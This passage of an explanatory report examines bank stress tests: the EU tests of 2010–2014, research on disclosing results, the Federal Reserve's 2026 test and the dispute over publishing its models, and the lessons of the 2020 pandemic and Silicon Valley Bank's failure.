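Critics complained most about the treatment of government bonds. A bank divides its bonds between a trading book, which holds what it plans to sell, and a banking book, which holds what it plans to keep. If a bond falls from 100 to 80, the bank records a loss of 20 if the bond is in the trading book, but usually records no loss if it is in the banking book and the bank expects the government to repay. In CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the price falls applied only to the trading book, although banks kept the vast majority of their government bonds in the banking book.

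In 2011 the EBA made banks set aside more money against losses on government bonds in the banking book, but its scenario still didn't include a government default. The EBA said this was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent one. An official scenario in which Greece defaulted would have looked like a prediction or a plan. The test therefore left out the event that worried investors most, but the EBA published each bank's holdings of government debt in detail, so investors could work out the losses from a default themselves.

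The European scenarios were mild in absolute terms. The 2010 adverse scenario had the euro area's economy shrinking by 0.2 percent and then 0.6 percent, when the EU's economy had just shrunk by 4.2 percent in a single year. But compared with the forecasts of the time, it was about as harsh as the American one. In both, economic growth over two years was about three percentage points below the baseline, and in the 2011 European test the gap was four points. A mild recession therefore can't be the main reason the Europeans found so little.

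The choice of threshold probably mattered more in 2010. CEBS looked only at Tier 1 capital, which includes preferred shares and similar instruments. In the US test, almost the entire shortfall was in common equity, and the Federal Reserve reported virtually none in Tier 1 as a whole. If US regulators had used the European threshold, they too would have had very little shortfall to report. The EBA corrected this in 2011 by switching to Core Tier 1, which is mostly common equity.

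The data were also weak. In 2011 the banks calculated their own results, and national supervisors checked them. The EBA then had 15 people and four months to review the figures for 91 banks, and it had no direct access to the banks. Nobody examined whether the loans were worth what the banks claimed. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* (Ong and Pazarbasioglu, 2013) lists the perceived independence of the tester among the conditions for a credible test. The national officials on the EBA's board were supposed to act only in the interest of the EU, but they told the auditors that they mainly represented their own countries. Japan had a similar problem during its long banking crisis. According to Judge, its regulators relied on the banks' overly optimistic assessments of their own loans until the early 2000s, and the true state of the loans became clear only when the regulators made their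 own assessments.

Finally, Europe had no common backstop. Some countries had rescue funds ready in 2010, but a national fund depends on its government's credit, and Ireland's was in doubt. Judge reports that European regulators had no authority to recapitalise banks on a large scale, that everyone knew this, and that markets hardly reacted to the 2010 results.

These explanations fit different banks. Better loan data might have exposed Bankia, but not Dexia, which ran out of willing lenders. Neither European test covered liquidity, so Dexia might have passed even with a much higher capital threshold.

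After Dexia's rescue, EU leaders ordered a new exercise. The National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* explained that banks had to value their government bonds at market prices, hold extra capital against the difference, and reach a Core Tier 1 ratio of 9 percent by June 2012. The 27 banks that fell short strengthened their capital by €116 billion. Part of the increase from the July test's €2.5 billion came from the higher target, so the increase doesn't measure how wrong that test had been. The auditors credited the exercise with helping to restore confidence.

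### The 2014 review of banks' assets

The European Central Bank (ECB) was due to take over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 and had good reason to look for hidden losses first. Before running the stress test, it therefore carried out an asset quality review, in which supervisors and outside auditors examined samples of loan files and the valuations of collateral.

This changes where the calculation starts. The bank in the earlier CET1 example started with 12 of capital and ended with a ratio of 9 percent. If reviewers find that its loans are worth 4 less than the accounts show, it starts with 8 and ends with 5 percent under the same scenario, which would have been below the ECB's threshold of 5.5 percent.

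The ECB reviewed 130 banks. It cut the value of their assets by €48 billion and classified another €136 billion of loans as troubled. It found that 25 banks had been short of capital by a total of €25 billion at the end of 2013, though 12 had since made up their shortfalls. The EBA coordinated a parallel stress test of 123 banks across the whole EU.

Dexia fell €340 million short in the ECB's test, according to VRT NWS's *Dexia fails ECB stress test*. It was already winding down after a third government bailout. Belgium's central bank cleared it anyway, reasoning that state guarantees allowed Dexia to hold its government bonds until they were repaid, so losses at market prices didn't matter. Without those losses, its capital ratio in the adverse scenario was 7.6 percent, as Reuters' *Belgian central bank clears two banks after failing ECB test* reported. A government backstop can therefore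 change a bank's test result as well as cover a capital shortfall.

The argument over scenarios continued after the asset review. City AM's *European banking stress tests too soft, auditor group warns* describes a later audit in which the European Court of Auditors criticised a scenario for being hardest on several large economies instead of on the countries that the last recession had hurt most. Most of those large economies had come through the recession quite well.

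### What investors learned

If a stress test gives investors new information, share prices should move when the results come out. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), by Morgan, Peristiani and Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined whether they did. It found that investors had largely worked out in advance which of the 19 companies would need capital, but not how much, and that share prices fell for banks whose shortfall was larger than expected. A list of passes and failures would therefore have given investors little new information, which supports the decision to publish figures for each bank.

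Share prices can also be used to check official results. In *Testing macroprudential stress tests* (2014), Acharya, Engle and Pierret compared regulators' tests with a measure based only on public data. The measure estimates how far a bank's shares would fall if the stock market dropped by 40 percent over six months, and whether the bank's remaining market value would be large enough relative to its assets. Suppose a US bank owes 950 and its shares are worth 50. If the crash halved its share price, it would have 25 left to support 975 of assets. The measure requires 8 percent, or 78, so the bank would be 53 short.

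The researchers found that this method ranked banks very differently from the official tests, which measured shortfalls against risk-weighted assets. The rankings were closer when the researchers measured the official shortfalls against total assets instead. When Europe's debt crisis deepened in 2011, the banks with the best risk-weighted ratios did no better than the rest. A likely reason is that the rules let banks give most European government bonds a weight of zero. A bank full of such bonds could report a high ratio with little capital, even if investors were worried about the governments.

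The market measure can be misleading, though, because share prices fall in a panic, rise when investors expect a rescue, and were high just before the 2008 crisis.

### How much to publish

Publishing results has two main benefits. Investors can charge weak banks more for funding, which gives managers a reason to run them better, and outsiders can check whether the regulator is doing its job. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014), Goldstein and Sapra set these against several costs. Lenders may all flee a bank after a mildly bad result because each expects the others to flee. Managers may aim for a good score at the expense of sound lending. Traders may stop researching banks themselves, leaving regulators with less to learn from market prices. (Publishing a test's models and scenarios in advance is a separate matter.)

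Disclosure can also prevent banks from sharing risks, just as homeowners could not insure one another against fire if they knew whose house would burn. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, and Goldstein and Leitner modeled it for banks in *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018).

In a simplified example, three banks must each repay 100 tomorrow and can raise the money only by selling their loans today. Bank A's loans are worth 130, Bank B's 80 and Bank C's 30. The regulator knows what each bank's loans are worth. Investors know the three values but not which bank has which, and they pay what they expect the loans to be worth.

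| What the regulator publishes | What investors pay | Banks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 for each bank's loans | None |
| The value of each bank's loans | 130, 80 and 30 | A |
| "A and B pass, C fails" | 105 each for A and B, 30 for C | A and B |

Partial disclosure saves the most banks because investors can't tell Bank B from the stronger Bank A. The regulator doesn't deceive them, since they know that one of the two passing banks is weak and the price of 105 is correct on average. In better times the regulator should disclose nothing. If Bank C's loans were worth 95, investors would pay about 102 for each bank's loans and all three would survive, whereas full disclosure would still save only Bank A. Judge draws a similar lesson from 2009, that new information helps most when fear leads investors to assume the worst about what they don't know.

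This works only if the regulator is strict. If it also passes Bank C, investors can't learn anything from a pass and go back to paying 80, which may be why markets barely reacted when 84 of 91 European banks passed in 2010. The arrangement could also break down because Bank A receives only 105 for loans worth 130. It would gain by opening its books to investors, and Bank B would then fail. Feldberg (2024), who analysed banks for the Federal Reserve during the 2009 test, told Congress that regulators should reveal enough for investors to judge banks' risks but not so much that they cause a panic. It is hard to know in advance how much that is.

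A backstop removes much of the dilemma. The regulator in the example could provide 90 of public money, 20 to Bank B and 70 to Bank C, and publish everything, and all three banks would survive. Taxpayers would then bear losses that Bank A's shareholders bear under partial disclosure.

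## The Federal Reserve's annual test and the dispute over publishing its models

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stress tests of large banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now tests the largest banks every year and most others with at least $100 billion of assets every second year. In the 2009 test, banks made the initial estimates of their own losses. The Federal Reserve has since built its own models to estimate losses, and since 2020 it has used the results to set part of each bank's capital requirement. Because a single equation in these models can affect how much a bank may pay its shareholders, banks have fought to see the equations.

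### The 2026 test step by step

The 2026 test covered 32 banks and started from their positions at the end of 2025. Banks regularly send the Federal Reserve detailed data on their loans, securities and trading. To these data the Federal Reserve applies a scenario, which in 2026 was a severe global recession with particular stress in property and corporate debt. The results published by the Federal Reserve (2026) set the scenario beside the previous year's:

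| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Rise in unemployment, percentage points | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield at its lowest | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The Federal Reserve's rules for designing scenarios normally require unemployment to peak at 10 percent or higher. Barr explained that this makes the shock larger when the economy is doing well, to offset the way a boom makes borrowers look safer than they are.

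The supervisory models then estimate losses for each kind of loan from the default rate and the loss on each default. For example, a home worth 100 might have a mortgage of 80. If house prices fall by 30 percent, the home is worth 70. If the borrower then defaults, the bank recovers 60 after selling costs of 10 and loses 20, a quarter of the loan. If 8 percent of such borrowers default, the bank loses 2 percent of the money it lent (0.08 × 0.25).

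Other models project each bank's income and running costs. Ten banks with large trading, processing or custody businesses also face extra market stresses, which can include a sudden shock to prices or the failure of their largest trading partner. For all 32 banks together, the projections for the nine quarters from January 2026 to March 2028 were as follows:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
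| Interest earned, minus interest paid | 1,270.4 |
| Fees and other income | 994.8 |
| Running costs, including fraud, lawsuits and similar losses | −1,546.1 |
| Money set aside for bad loans | −634.7 |
| Losses on trading, securities and other items | −83.1 |
| Profit before tax | 1.2 |

Total losses came to about $708 billion. They included roughly $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement (2026). The banks' ordinary income just covered the losses over the whole period, but the losses came earlier than the income, so the combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7 percent by the end. With risk-weighted assets of $12.6 trillion, the 1.6-point fall equals about $200 billion of capital.

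The Federal Reserve assumes a static balance sheet, so no bank can improve its result by cutting its lending. All 32 banks kept their capital ratios above the 4.5 percent minimum. First Citizens came closest, falling from 11.2 to 6.7 percent, while the ratio of Charles Schwab, a broker with few risky loans, never fell below its starting point.

The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in any year from 2020 to 2025. Compared with the 2025 test, higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each lowered the combined ratio by about 0.2 points, but higher interest income raised it by 0.5 points. Part of that increase came from the scenario, in which interest rates fell less, and part from the banks' strong earnings in 2025, because the models project higher income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. A good year can therefore make the next test easier, even though the Federal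 Reserve designs the scenario to have the opposite effect.

### From the result to a capital requirement

The stress capital buffer comes on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. The Federal Reserve calculates it as the larger of two numbers:

Stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in CET1 ratio + planned dividends / risk-weighted assets)

The fall is the bank's starting ratio minus its lowest projected ratio. The dividends are those the bank plans to pay on its ordinary shares over four quarters, and the formula adds them separately because the Federal Reserve assumes in the test that the bank pays none.

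Citigroup started the 2026 test at 13.2 percent and fell to 10.3 percent, a drop of 2.9 points. The published results don't include planned dividends, but suppose Citigroup's came to 0.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets:

2.9 + 0.4 = 3.3 percent

Citigroup's buffer would be 3.3 percent, above the 2.5 percent floor, and its minimum plus the buffer would be 7.8 percent. It must also hold a surcharge because it is one of the largest global banks. Wells Fargo's capital ratio fell by only 1.4 points, from 10.6 to 9.2 percent. Its buffer would rise above the floor only if its planned dividends exceeded 1.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

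Banks that drop below their full capital requirement face limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* noted. A poor test result can raise that requirement even for a bank that ends the test far above the legal minimum. But the buffers set by the test vary less between banks than the published ratios do. In 2026, capital ratios fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks, so all 20 would have had the same minimum buffer before dividends were added.

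These calculations are only illustrations, because the 2026 results don't change any bank's buffer. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Barr dissented because the decision tied capital requirements to out-of-date information about the banks' risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

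### The part that judged management

From 2011 the Federal Reserve also judged how well each bank planned its capital. Each bank ran the scenario through its own models, and supervisors examined its forecasts, its risk management and how its leaders made decisions. If they found the planning poor, the Federal Reserve could object to the bank's plan and restrict payments to shareholders, even if the bank had enough capital. It did this to Citigroup in 2014.

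Banks complained that these judgements were subjective, that the test was separate from the ordinary capital rules, and that its unpredictability led them to hold more capital than they needed. When the Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020, it dropped the qualitative objection and moved the review of capital planning into ordinary bank examinations. Barr, who later led the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, said that the change was meant to make the process consistent and predictable but may have made the test less valuable, because the board could consider fewer facts about each bank.

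Under the old process, a bank's managers had to defend their own forecasts and could fail publicly if those forecasts were poor. The Federal Reserve can now calculate a bank's buffer without anyone at the bank thinking about the scenario. The change also weakened the case for keeping the models secret. An examiner's judgement of a bank's management is hard to write down as a public rule, but a formula that sets a binding requirement is much like other regulations, which US agencies normally have to publish in draft and open to comment.

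### The lawsuit and the new rules

The Federal Reserve had always disclosed some information about its models. In 2019 it agreed to publish much more about how they worked, but said it wanted to keep its ability to test banks independently (Federal Reserve, 2019). It still withheld enough detail to stop banks from reproducing the results exactly.

In December 2024 several bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios for public comment before using them to set capital requirements. The same month, the Federal Reserve announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) that it would seek comment on both. Barr says the Federal Reserve made the announcement both in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it.

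In April 2025 the board proposed averaging each bank's last two test results. A staff memo, the Federal Reserve's *Proposed rule to reduce the volatility of the stress capital buffer requirement* (2025), also recommended that new buffers take effect on 1 January instead of 1 October, which would give banks longer to prepare. In October the board published its models, along with proposed changes to them and proposed scenarios for 2026. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the proposed timetable would require the Federal Reserve to publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comment and finalize them by 15 February.

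The board adopted the rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve must now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. It also reports that averaging begins in 2028, so that both results in the first average come from models that have been through public comment, and that the board opened a further 60-day consultation on how it models fees and other non-interest income.

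As of December 2026, the models are public, the old buffers remain in force, and the first buffers based on the revised models are due in 2027.

### The case for openness

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the due-process argument when the board released its October 2025 proposals. She said capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, 2025). A bank that must raise its capital because of a model's estimate can't challenge the estimate if it doesn't know how the model works. A statement of support published by the Federal Reserve (2025) gave two other reasons for openness: it would increase confidence in the test's fairness, and outside comments would help the board improve its models.

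Outside comments could make the models more accurate. Economists can check whether published equations fit past losses, even though no one can check a projection against a recession that never happens. Frame and colleagues ran this kind of check on the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but only after both companies had failed.

Banks also want requirements that change less from year to year. The combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by 1.8 in 2025. A bank that expects such swings may hold spare capital in case of a harsh result, or cut lending after one.

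A two-year average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces. If results vary at random around a steady level, averaging therefore halves the usual yearly change. 信報's *聯儲局決定大型銀行年度壓力測試調整方案* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve likewise expects the new rules to reduce volatility by about 50 percent without materially changing the overall amount of capital. The drawback is that the average is slow to reflect new risk. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected fall rises from 3 points to 5, the average is only 4 in the first year. Averaging doesn't require publishing the models, so the board could have adopted it and kept them secret.

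### The case against

Barr has made the most detailed case against full disclosure. In the September 2025 speech he compared it to handing out the questions before an exam. In his October *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he gave ten reasons for voting against the proposals. The evidence for some of these reasons is much better than for others.

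In the late 2010s, some banks gamed the test by buying "macro hedges", contracts that pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

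Banks managed this while the full models were still secret, so secrecy limited gaming but didn't prevent it. A bank could guess that the next scenario would include a deep recession, since every scenario did, but it could not easily find out for which kinds of loan the models predicted losses that were too low. A bank that has the equations can test thousands of possible portfolios and pick the one with the best result. An official quoted by GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, replied that examiners can watch for changes in banks' portfolios and act on them. That may work for an unusual contract that appears just before the test, but examiners would find it harder to object to a gradual move into an ordinary kind of loan, which a bank can always defend as a business decision.

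The Federal Reserve published the draft 2026 scenarios on 24 October 2025 but measured banks' positions on 31 December, which gave banks more than two months to rearrange their portfolios. The October proposal would move the measurement date to 30 September, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. Banks would then see each year's draft scenarios only after the measurement date. They could still adjust to the models, which change much less than the scenarios.

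Barr also expects the comment process to weaken the test over time. Banks will object only to what raises their requirements, so each round of changes is likely to favour them. Other groups can comment, but they lack the banks' data and have less money at stake. The first round gives his view only limited support. Barr called the proposed 2026 scenario one of the milder ones, and output falls much less in it than in the 2025 scenario, but commercial property and share prices fall further. There is also little sign that the comments softened the scenarios, since the Federal Reserve (2026) described the final versions as substantially similar to its proposals.

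According to Barr, using the proposed models for loan losses, trading losses and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised the projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The board said that changes to the income model would largely cancel this out. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on figures from the banks, and the banks would gain from making those figures more optimistic.

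One of Barr's technical objections is that the new mortgage model makes less allowance for differences between regions, which can hide losses. Suppose house prices fall by 10 percent in one region and 50 percent in another, and each home was worth 100 and had a mortgage of 80. Ignoring selling costs, a default costs the bank nothing in the first region and 30 in the second, or 15 on average. If the model applies the average price fall of 30 percent everywhere, the estimated loss is only 10. This objection concerns the model's design rather than its publication, and publication allows outsiders to check it. Barr could reply that the board weakened the models in the same package that opened them to comment, before the banks had responded.

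Barr also fears a "model monoculture". If a bank's capital requirement depends on the Federal Reserve's model, the bank has less reason to pay for a good model of its own. Suppose the public model predicts losses of 5 percent on two kinds of loan, but the true figure for one of them is 8 percent. Lenders charge more for the riskier kind, so a bank can earn more by switching to it without needing any more capital. Ten banks with independent models that make different mistakes are unlikely to all switch, but ten that rely on the same model might, and a recession would then hurt them all at once. The argument is plausible, but Barr gives no measure of how far banks already copy the Federal Reserve. The board acknowledged that gaming would increase but, according to Barr, did not try to estimate how much this would lower capital.

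### How predictable the test already was

In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the losses that the Federal Reserve projected for the same banks in different years. The projections for 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew a bank's projected losses in one test could predict those in the next quite accurately. The projections were also surprisingly similar across different scenarios, both by bank and by type of loan. They concluded that the tests probably became less informative as they became more predictable.

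The finding covers only one pair of early years, and only 18 banks took part in the 2013 test, but it is a problem for both sides. If one year's results were such a good guide to the next year's, banks could not have been completely unable to predict how they would do, and secrecy was not providing much of the surprise that Barr values. If different scenarios rank banks in nearly the same order, changing the hypothetical recession each year also adds less information than it appears to.

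The finding is consistent with the banks' complaint about volatility, because buffers depend on income as well as losses and can vary a good deal even when the pattern of losses is steady. In the 2026 test, the banks' projected losses and their projected income before losses were both a little over $700 billion, and the change in capital depended on the small gap between them. If the models had projected 5 percent less income, the banks would have had about $36 billion less before tax by the end of the test, or 0.3 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

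A bank can use last year's results to predict its score if it carries on as before. With a published model, it can also calculate its score for a portfolio it doesn't yet hold, which is what it needs to game the test.

### Effects on lending

Studies of lending show that banks change their business in response to the tests. In *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (2018), Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that tested banks reduced the supply of credit to companies, especially relatively risky ones. This is evidence that the banks cut back on risky lending to protect their capital. The alternative hypothesis was that they might take more risk because the tests marked them as too important to fail.

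That may be what the regulators wanted, but the tested banks are the biggest banks, and they faced many other new rules in the same years. Kristle Cortés, Yuliya Demyanyk and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020) by comparing banks that the tests affected more with banks affected less. The more affected banks made fewer small-business loans and charged higher interest on them, mainly to risky borrowers. They mostly raised rates where they had branches near the borrower, and so knew the local market, and mostly cut lending where they had no branches nearby.

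Total lending to small businesses did not fall, however. Smaller banks took a larger share in places that had relied on the tested banks. This was good for borrowers, and it weakens the claim that the tests deprive the economy of credit. It is less clearly good for regulators, since some of the risk moved to banks that the Federal Reserve doesn't stress test.

Neither study compared secret models with published ones, so they can't settle the dispute. But they give more reason to get the models right, because banks adjust their lending in response to the test. If a model exaggerates the losses on small-business loans, banks will cut back on sound lending, and outside criticism could help correct the error. Banks will also shift towards any loans whose losses a model understates.

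### A test without a capital formula

Barr's own solution is to stop using the results to calculate buffers. The Federal Reserve would still run the tests and publish each bank's results, but a fixed rule would set the buffers. He thinks this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models and let supervisors change them quickly and try several scenarios. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who works on banking policy at the campaign group Better Markets, takes a similar position and wants the test to become a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

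The banks have a strong interest in the final requirements. After all of them passed the 2026 test, the largest paid shareholders a record amount in dividends and share buybacks. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) opposed a wider set of changes to the capital rules, partly because those changes and the stress test reforms would together lower common equity requirements. He therefore wants any separation to leave the total amount of capital unchanged. Most banks would keep a buffer of 2.5 percent, and the biggest trading banks would face an extra requirement linked to their trading risks.

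Barr accepts that fixed buffers would fit individual banks less well. In the 2026 test, First Citizens' capital ratio fell by 4.5 percentage points, while that of PNC, a larger regional bank, fell by 0.3. Under a fixed rule, both would probably have the same 2.5 percent buffer unless the Federal Reserve ordered First Citizens to hold more, which Barr would have it do only in exceptional cases.

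## The 2020 shutdown and Silicon Valley Bank: scenarios the tests left out

Twice in three years, US banks faced events that the Federal Reserve's scenarios did not contain. The first was the pandemic. In the severe scenario of the Fed's *2020 Supervisory Scenarios for Annual Stress Tests Required under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2020), published that February, unemployment rose to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2021 and output fell by about 8.5 percent. Actual unemployment jumped from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April. Output fell by about 9 percent in two quarters, then regained most of the loss in the next.

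The scenario got the depth of the fall in output about right, but it understated unemployment and unfolded much too slowly. It also overstated the fall in asset prices, with share prices halving and house prices dropping by 28 percent. Actual share prices plunged in March but recovered within months, and house prices kept rising.

### The extra scenarios of 2020

In early April, Federal Reserve staff wrote three more scenarios and applied them to the 33 banks in that year's test. In the V-shaped scenario the recession was very deep but short, in the U-shaped one it dragged on, and in the W-shaped one a second outbreak caused a second slump. The Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) gave these results in June:

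| | February scenario | V-shaped | U-shaped | W-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10.0% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Fall in output | 8.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| Loan losses over nine quarters, billions of dollars | 430 | 560 | 700 | 680 |
| Lowest combined CET1 ratio | 9.9% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Level at or below which the weakest quarter of banks fell | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

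The V-shaped scenario had the highest unemployment of the three but did the least damage, so the length of the slump mattered more to the banks than the severity of its worst month. In the W-shaped scenario, a quarter of the banks ended up near or below the 4.5 percent minimum, a risk that the February scenario had not revealed.

The staff also had to change the method. The annual test holds each bank's balance sheet constant, but companies had drawn heavily on their credit lines in March, so the staff added 12 percent to the banks' corporate loans. They also lowered the credit ratings of borrowers in industries such as retail and travel by a full letter grade, because the usual scenarios could not represent a collapse in demand for particular services. The banks had similar trouble with their own models, and many relied on managers' judgement instead.

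The Federal Reserve then suspended share buybacks, capped dividends and ordered every bank to submit a new capital plan. It ran a second full test that autumn. In the severe scenario, described in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Scenarios*, unemployment peaked at 12.5 percent and output fell by 3.25 percent. The peak was higher than in February's scenario, but unemployment rose only three percentage points because it started above 9 percent. In an alternative scenario, charted by the Federal Reserve (2020), unemployment peaked at about 11 percent. In December the Federal Reserve reported that the banks as a group would stay well above the minimum in both scenarios.

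No large US bank failed in 2020. The tests deserve some credit because they had helped raise the banks' capital beforehand. According to Barr, the largest banks' common equity had risen from roughly 5 percent of risk-weighted assets around the time of the financial crisis to 12 percent or more. In the W-shaped scenario, the combined ratio fell by 4.3 points, from 12.0 to 7.7 percent, and the same fall from 5 percent would have left less than 1 percent.

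But the losses in these scenarios did not occur, largely because the government gave many borrowers money to pay their bills. Congress raised unemployment benefits, sent money to households and funded loans to small businesses, while the Federal Reserve set up lending programmes. The June analysis left out nearly all of this support, and the banks' own forecasts depended heavily on whether there would be more of it. The events of 2020 therefore show that well-capitalised banks can get through a shutdown with enormous public support, but they are poor evidence of how the banks would have fared without it.

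### How rising interest rates broke a bank

The second event was a rapid rise in interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life sciences companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investors put large sums into those companies. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low.

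A bond's payments are fixed, so its price falls when new bonds pay more. Suppose a bank has 50 of loans and cash and 50 of ten-year bonds that pay 2 percent a year. It owes depositors 92, which leaves 8 of equity. If the market rate rises to 5 percent, the price of each 100 of bonds becomes:

2 × 7.72 + 100 × 0.614 = 76.8

Here 7.72 is the value today of receiving 1 a year for ten years at a rate of 5 percent, and 0.614 is the value today of receiving 1 in ten years. The bank's bonds are now worth 38.4. It has lost 11.6, which is more than its equity, even though every bond will still pay in full.

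Capital ratios can leave out such a loss. At the end of 2022 SVB reported a CET1 ratio of 12.1 percent, which the rules allowed it to calculate without counting the fall in the value of bonds it might sell. The Federal Reserve later calculated that including that loss would have cut the ratio to 10.4 percent. SVB had a bigger loss on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. Its annual accounts put that loss at about $15 billion, more than its $13.7 billion of CET1 capital. The economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that no stress test was needed to find that SVB was probably insolvent at market prices, because public data had already shown it.

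### Why the supervisory test missed it

SVB never took the Federal Reserve's test. Under the rules in force until 2018, it would have done so in 2020 and every year after that. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the stricter rules applied automatically from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion, and left the Federal Reserve to decide about banks with more than $100 billion. The Federal Reserve chose to test most of those only every second year, after a transition period. SVB crossed the $100 billion line in June 2021, so its first test would have come in 2024. It had also stopped having to run an annual test of its own. (The thresholds may soon change again. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express among the main beneficiaries of a proposed update.)

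An earlier test might well have made SVB look safer than it was. Except in 2013 and 2015, the scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling short-term interest rates (CU Times, 2023). In February 2022, US inflation was above 7 percent, but in that month's severe scenario it stayed below 2 percent into 2025 (Fortune, 2023). *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (Barr, 2023) traced this to the Federal Reserve's rules for designing scenarios, which require a jump in unemployment and a steep fall in house prices. In the past, these have usually come with low inflation and falling rates. For the bank in the example, a fall in the market rate from 2 to 1 percent would add 4.7 to the value of its bonds, raising its equity at market prices from 8 to 12.7 before any losses on loans.

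The Federal Reserve (2023) completed a review of the failure that April. Its staff had less than seven weeks and acknowledged that they were working with hindsight. They blamed first SVB's directors and managers, and then supervisors who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and were slow to make it fix them. They also criticised the looser rules and less assertive supervision that came in after 2018. They concluded that the removal or delay of stress-test requirements "may have contributed" to weak planning at SVB, but did not claim that the supervisory test would have caught the problem.

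SVB's own tests had revealed part of the problem. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its internal test of whether it could find enough cash in a crisis. The Federal Reserve found that the bank's managers arranged some extra funding but also switched to milder assumptions. A few months earlier, when SVB broke its own limit on interest-rate risk, they had changed their assumption about how long depositors would stay.

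Supervisors also had warnings about SVB, so a better scenario would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result. According to *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, a June 2022 staff report listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. In February 2023 staff used SVB as an example when they briefed the board on rising rates. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's inspector general still concluded that examiners should have looked more closely at the risk from rising rates (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)).

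### The speed of the withdrawals

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion after tax and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. The two sums together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. State regulators closed SVB on 10 March.

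The Federal Reserve's capital test doesn't cover a run like this. A separate liquidity rule requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress, but SVB was exempt from it. Under the pre-2019 version of the rule, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more of these assets in February 2023, roughly a third of what depositors withdrew on 9 March alone. SVB also didn't test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022. According to the review, better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly.

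Federal Reserve staff had studied falling bond values and pressure on deposits, but not the possibility that most of a bank's depositors might leave within two days. Feldberg cited Silicon Valley Bank as an example when he told Congress that stress tests aren't the right tool for every risk.

### What a single scenario hides

Even a scenario with rising rates could have given false comfort if it stopped just short of the point at which depositors ran. A cliff edge is a point where slightly worse conditions cause a sudden, much larger failure, and a single test result can't show how close a bank is to one.

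Suppose the bank in the example, now called Bank A, records a loss only on the bonds it sells. If rates rise by one percentage point, its depositors stay and it sells nothing. If they rise by two points, some depositors leave and it has to sell 10 of its bonds at a loss of 16 percent. If they rise by three points, there is a run and it has to sell all 50 at a loss of 23 percent. Bank B also starts with 8 of equity but has steadier depositors, and it loses 0.8 for each point that rates rise.

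| Rise in interest rates | Bank A's remaining equity | Bank B's remaining equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.0 | 7.2 |
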